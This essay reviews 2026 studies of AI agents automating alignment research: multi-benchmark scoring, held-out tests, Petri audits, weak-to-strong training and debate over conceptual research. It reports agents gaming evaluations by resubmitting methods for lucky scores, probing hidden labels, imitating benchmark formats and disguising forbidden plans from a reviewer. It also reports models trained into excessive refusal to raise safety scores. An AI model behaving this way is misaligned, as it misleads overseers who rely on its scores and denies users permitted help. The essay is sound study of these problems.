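By 2026 AI agents could propose a method, train a model with it, check the score and try again, which is the work that the argument for benchmarks assigns to a community of researchers. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported the most direct test so far of using compute to raise safety scores. Agents worked on ten alignment failures and raised the scores on all ten, and the gains carried over to tests the agents had never seen. The experiments also revealed several ways a safety score can rise without the model becoming safer.

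### How the agents worked

Each run targeted one failure in one small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five research agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores levelled off. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and sent its code to the monitor for approval. The approved code trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator returned the scores. Agents posted their results and code to a shared forum with a leaderboard, much as DARPA's contestants had to disclose their methods. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's outputs.

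The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each failure. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test items, and they did not know the name of the held-out benchmark. MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval were used as further tests to check general capability. IFEval measures whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as using a required format.

For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed:

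closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b).

It then combined the k benchmarks with a geometric mean, the k-th root of their product:

G = (closed(1) × closed(2) × … × closed(k))^(1/k).

An invented example with three benchmarks shows the effect.

| | Untrained score | Score with method A | Gap closed by A | Score with method B | Gap closed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 80% | 0.80 | 50% |
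| Benchmark 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.75 | 50% |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 5% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Ordinary average | | | 55% | | 50% |
| Geometric mean | | | 32% | | 50% |

Method A has the higher ordinary average, even though it barely improves the score on the third benchmark. Method B has a much higher geometric mean. If A had not improved the third score at all, its geometric mean would have been zero, regardless of its results on the other two benchmarks.

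### Gains on tests the agents never saw

The table gives the best acceptable result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed on optimized benchmarks | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
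| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Social bias | Lets a person's social group shape what it writes | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% | Cases under European data protection law |
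| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | 41% | Unseen adventure games |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries against a text |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Conversations built on a false premise |

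For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Some of these tests are closer than others to the benchmarks that the agents optimized. The power-seeking and privacy tests come from those same benchmarks, with different games for power seeking and a different law for privacy, while the prompt injection test moves from plain text to an agent with tools. Chen and colleagues also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

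For each failure, the team chose the model with the most room to improve, and it excluded models that already scored above 0.9 on any of the benchmarks, which favoured large gains. This is a sensible way to test whether a fault can be trained away, but the percentages don't show how much the same methods would improve a model that has already had thorough safety training.

The auditing tool Petri provided a stricter test. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation meant to bring out the fault and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The team had used the held-out scores to decide which of the leading methods to test further, but it did not use the Petri scores to select anything, so they are cleaner evidence. The trained models did better than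 the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

For two failures, the team also audited methods from further down the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
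| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit score came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. From the middle to the top, the benchmark score kept rising but the audit score hardly moved. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods. Chen and colleagues leave the question open. In Koyejo's terms, the score was a good compass over most of the range but a poor one among the leading methods, where leaderboard competition takes place. A positive benchmark score also did not guarantee a benefit. On deception, one of the lowest-ranked methods scored slightly above zero but left the model worse than no training at all.

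### How far more searching helped

These runs use compute for the outer loop, which compares methods. Returns diminished quickly. On average across the ten failures, a run reached about 80 percent of its final score a quarter of the way through.

Two longer runs followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used Petri to score ten kinds of harm at once. The overall score was the share of the ten that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gaps closed on those that did. It reached 21.6 percent on the smaller model and 38.7 percent on the larger. The agents submitted the best method for the larger model 80 hours before the end of the run, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

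The range of methods open to the agents mattered more than the number of attempts they made. On sycophancy, when the team allowed only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap, even though the agents could create the examples however they liked. Also allowing a penalty that pulls the model's predictions towards those of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 percent. With no restriction on methods, the figure was 26.4 percent. Each variant was run only once, on a single failure, so the exact figures could easily shift, but the difference between the first and the last is large.

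The agents mostly found their methods in the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents then refined it over many rounds. The supply of published ideas may therefore also limit what this kind of search can find.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the experiment closest to practice, Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The two models have similar ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The early version had some initial training on alignment-relevant examples but lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent training methods, and it had to address all ten failures at once. The evaluator rejected attempts that made any failure significantly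 worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or raised the model's awareness of being tested.

After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Published recipes for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as many examples in their alignment stages.

Anthropic describes the result as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This comparison is too generous because Sonnet 5 optimized the same audit that supplied the final score, while production training also has to deal with many faults that the audit leaves out, including political bias. Nobody checked whether the repair survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, the result shows that a small, cheap set of examples can greatly improve a near-frontier model on the faults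 it targets. This is encouraging for the uptake premise, because a company has less reason to neglect a safety score when raising it takes 60 hours.

### Scores that rose for the wrong reasons

The gains depended on optimizing several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored a prompt-injection team on only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method did poorly on two related benchmarks that were normally optimized too, widening the gap by 11.9 percent on one and closing only 2.0 percent of it on the other. It still closed 69.4 percent of the gap on the usual held-out test, so researchers relying on that test alone would have judged the method a success.

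The results for jailbreaks were clearer. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimized different benchmarks, one of which was HarmBench. All three raised their own score, and the median agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 percent of the gap. On the benchmarks its team had not optimized, the winner's average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measurement premise therefore failed under optimization here, although it held elsewhere in the same laboratory with the same agents.

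The easiest way for the agents to get a high score was to make the model refuse more requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for methods that passed. One method produced a model that complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58 percent. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, one submission scored 48 percent, more than double the eventual winner's score, and beat the winner on nine of the ten harms. The evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 failed the same check.

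The check on general capability was much looser. MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten main runs, but reward-hacking training lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points, and instruction-following fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator passed these methods because it rejected a model only if the model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 test prompts and a starting score of 80 percent, a model's score has to fall by about 12 points before the intervals stop overlapping.

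Any one of these losses might be noise, but ten in a row are harder to dismiss. If training had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of ten losses would be about 1 in 1,000. The real chance is higher because the runs shared test prompts and some of the models, but the size of the losses also suggests that training had an effect. A customer would probably notice a model that ignores one more instruction in ten. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the appendix to the study doesn't support this.

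Some agents also cheated. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The count is a lower limit, since the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

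### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On four of those seven, a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, and the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat it.

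In Anthropic's chart for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent. Both figures are averages, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several search runs, while the humans' figure averages six separate ideas. The agents' best method scored only about a fifth higher on deception than the best human idea.

The human researchers were also severely handicapped, because they never saw a result and could not revise anything. Agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the highest score, which rewards luck as well as quality. If 150 methods were equally good and each score carried a random error of 3 points, the best would still appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks,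 agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, excluding graphics processors, and the human researchers were paid $150.

In a further 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas and did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the field's published literature, most of it written by people, so the result shows only that one extra human suggestion didn't help on these problems, not that human ideas add nothing.

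### An earlier experiment with a single score

Several features of the August study answer problems that appeared in a previous one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had given agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

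PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" the accuracy of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the ceiling is 80 and the student gets 75, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the task of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000.

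The method was less effective in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the agents' second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. One of the leading methods, applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, gained half a point, which is within the noise. The team tried only one idea in that test and used a crude way of measuring the model's preferences, so the result is weak evidence against the approach.

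The agents also found ways around the task that the researchers had not foreseen. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out the hidden labels one at a time by changing a single answer in their submission and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries and patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. In the August study, agents submit a trained model instead of answers, so they cannot work out labels this way. The study also uses several benchmarks, as Anthropic advised after the first study.

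Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. This makes the measurement premise unusually important, because a team of agents will keep raising a score for as long as someone pays for the compute, whereas a human researcher who senses that the metric no longer means much can switch to other work.

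### Research that no score can check

In an essay of April 2025, before either study, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a division of alignment research that helps estimate how much of it agents could take over in this way. One category is "number go up" research, where researchers use a quantitative metric to judge whether the work succeeded. His examples include reducing sycophancy and reward hacking and improving weak-to-strong training, which closely match the tasks the 2026 agents later worked on.

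A second kind of research resembles ordinary science. Researchers design experiments, interpret them and test the interpretation with further experiments, and they can't judge the results by a single number. Carlsmith puts much of empirical alignment research here and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of judging work in physics and biology. The remaining kind, conceptual research, involves identifying threats, setting overall strategy and judging whether the evidence shows that a system is safe enough. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree afterward. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to test methods for checking the conceptual work.

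Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are less hopeful, even about agents that have no hidden aims. They are concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. On such tasks, training an agent on human approval teaches it to produce work that people approve of, and the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are worst at catching.

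Combining evidence is one such task. For illustration, suppose ten papers each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, there is a 10 percent chance that they could all be wrong together. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share such assumptions, and nobody may notice which ones.

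Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that trial and error will correct these mistakes the way it usually has in science. In physics, a better experiment overturns a wrong theory, but a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anybody finds the error. They disagree with Carlsmith on this point, and who is right depends on the kind of failure. Trial and error works for sycophancy, because users notice it and are annoyed, and developers fix it, but it offers little help with a fault whose first clear sign would be a disaster.

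Chen and colleagues answer that their own task avoids the problem, because a benchmark measures whether a fix works and no fallible human has to judge it. But people chose the benchmarks, after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each, and people have to decide what a gain on them implies about a model in use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about exactly this kind of judgement. These judgements are manageable at present, since anyone can read a transcript and see that a small model has lied about the capital of Australia. Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong study, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that this will change once people no longer understand what models are doing, and that research would then feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

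### Benchmarks for the researchers themselves

If agents are to do research that no existing score can check, people need another way to test their skill at it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions whose answers the testers already know. An agent could try to continue a half-finished project from its notes and code, and testers could compare its progress with what the human team actually achieved. Non-experts could use agents to reproduce findings published after the agents' training data ends. Researchers could also test how well agents combine evidence by having them forecast sets of events that tend to happen together, where treating each event as independent gives the wrong answer.

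In another proposal, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. Like Marks's planted faults, the hidden errors provide an answer key, but they may be easier to find than errors agents make by accident.

These would be benchmarks in the full sense, and laboratories could compete on them. The attention premise seems fairly safe here, because companies also want capable research agents for commercial reasons. The measurement premise is harder to judge. Good results on finished projects are evidence that an agent can do the kind of research people have already done, and the hope is that this ability extends to unsolved problems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this can't be tested directly without a way to grade the harder work.

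They also expect agents to start designing their own alignment metrics. An error in a metric does more damage than an error in a single result because it affects everything later optimized against that metric.

For faults that do have scores, the obstacle is incomplete coverage. Agents can't optimize against a failure that nobody has noticed, or one too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take days to check. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to advance more slowly than capability for that reason. They propose training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from the history of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a full evaluation. The tool would shorten the time between finding a fault and starting to train it away, but someone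 would still have to find the first few examples.
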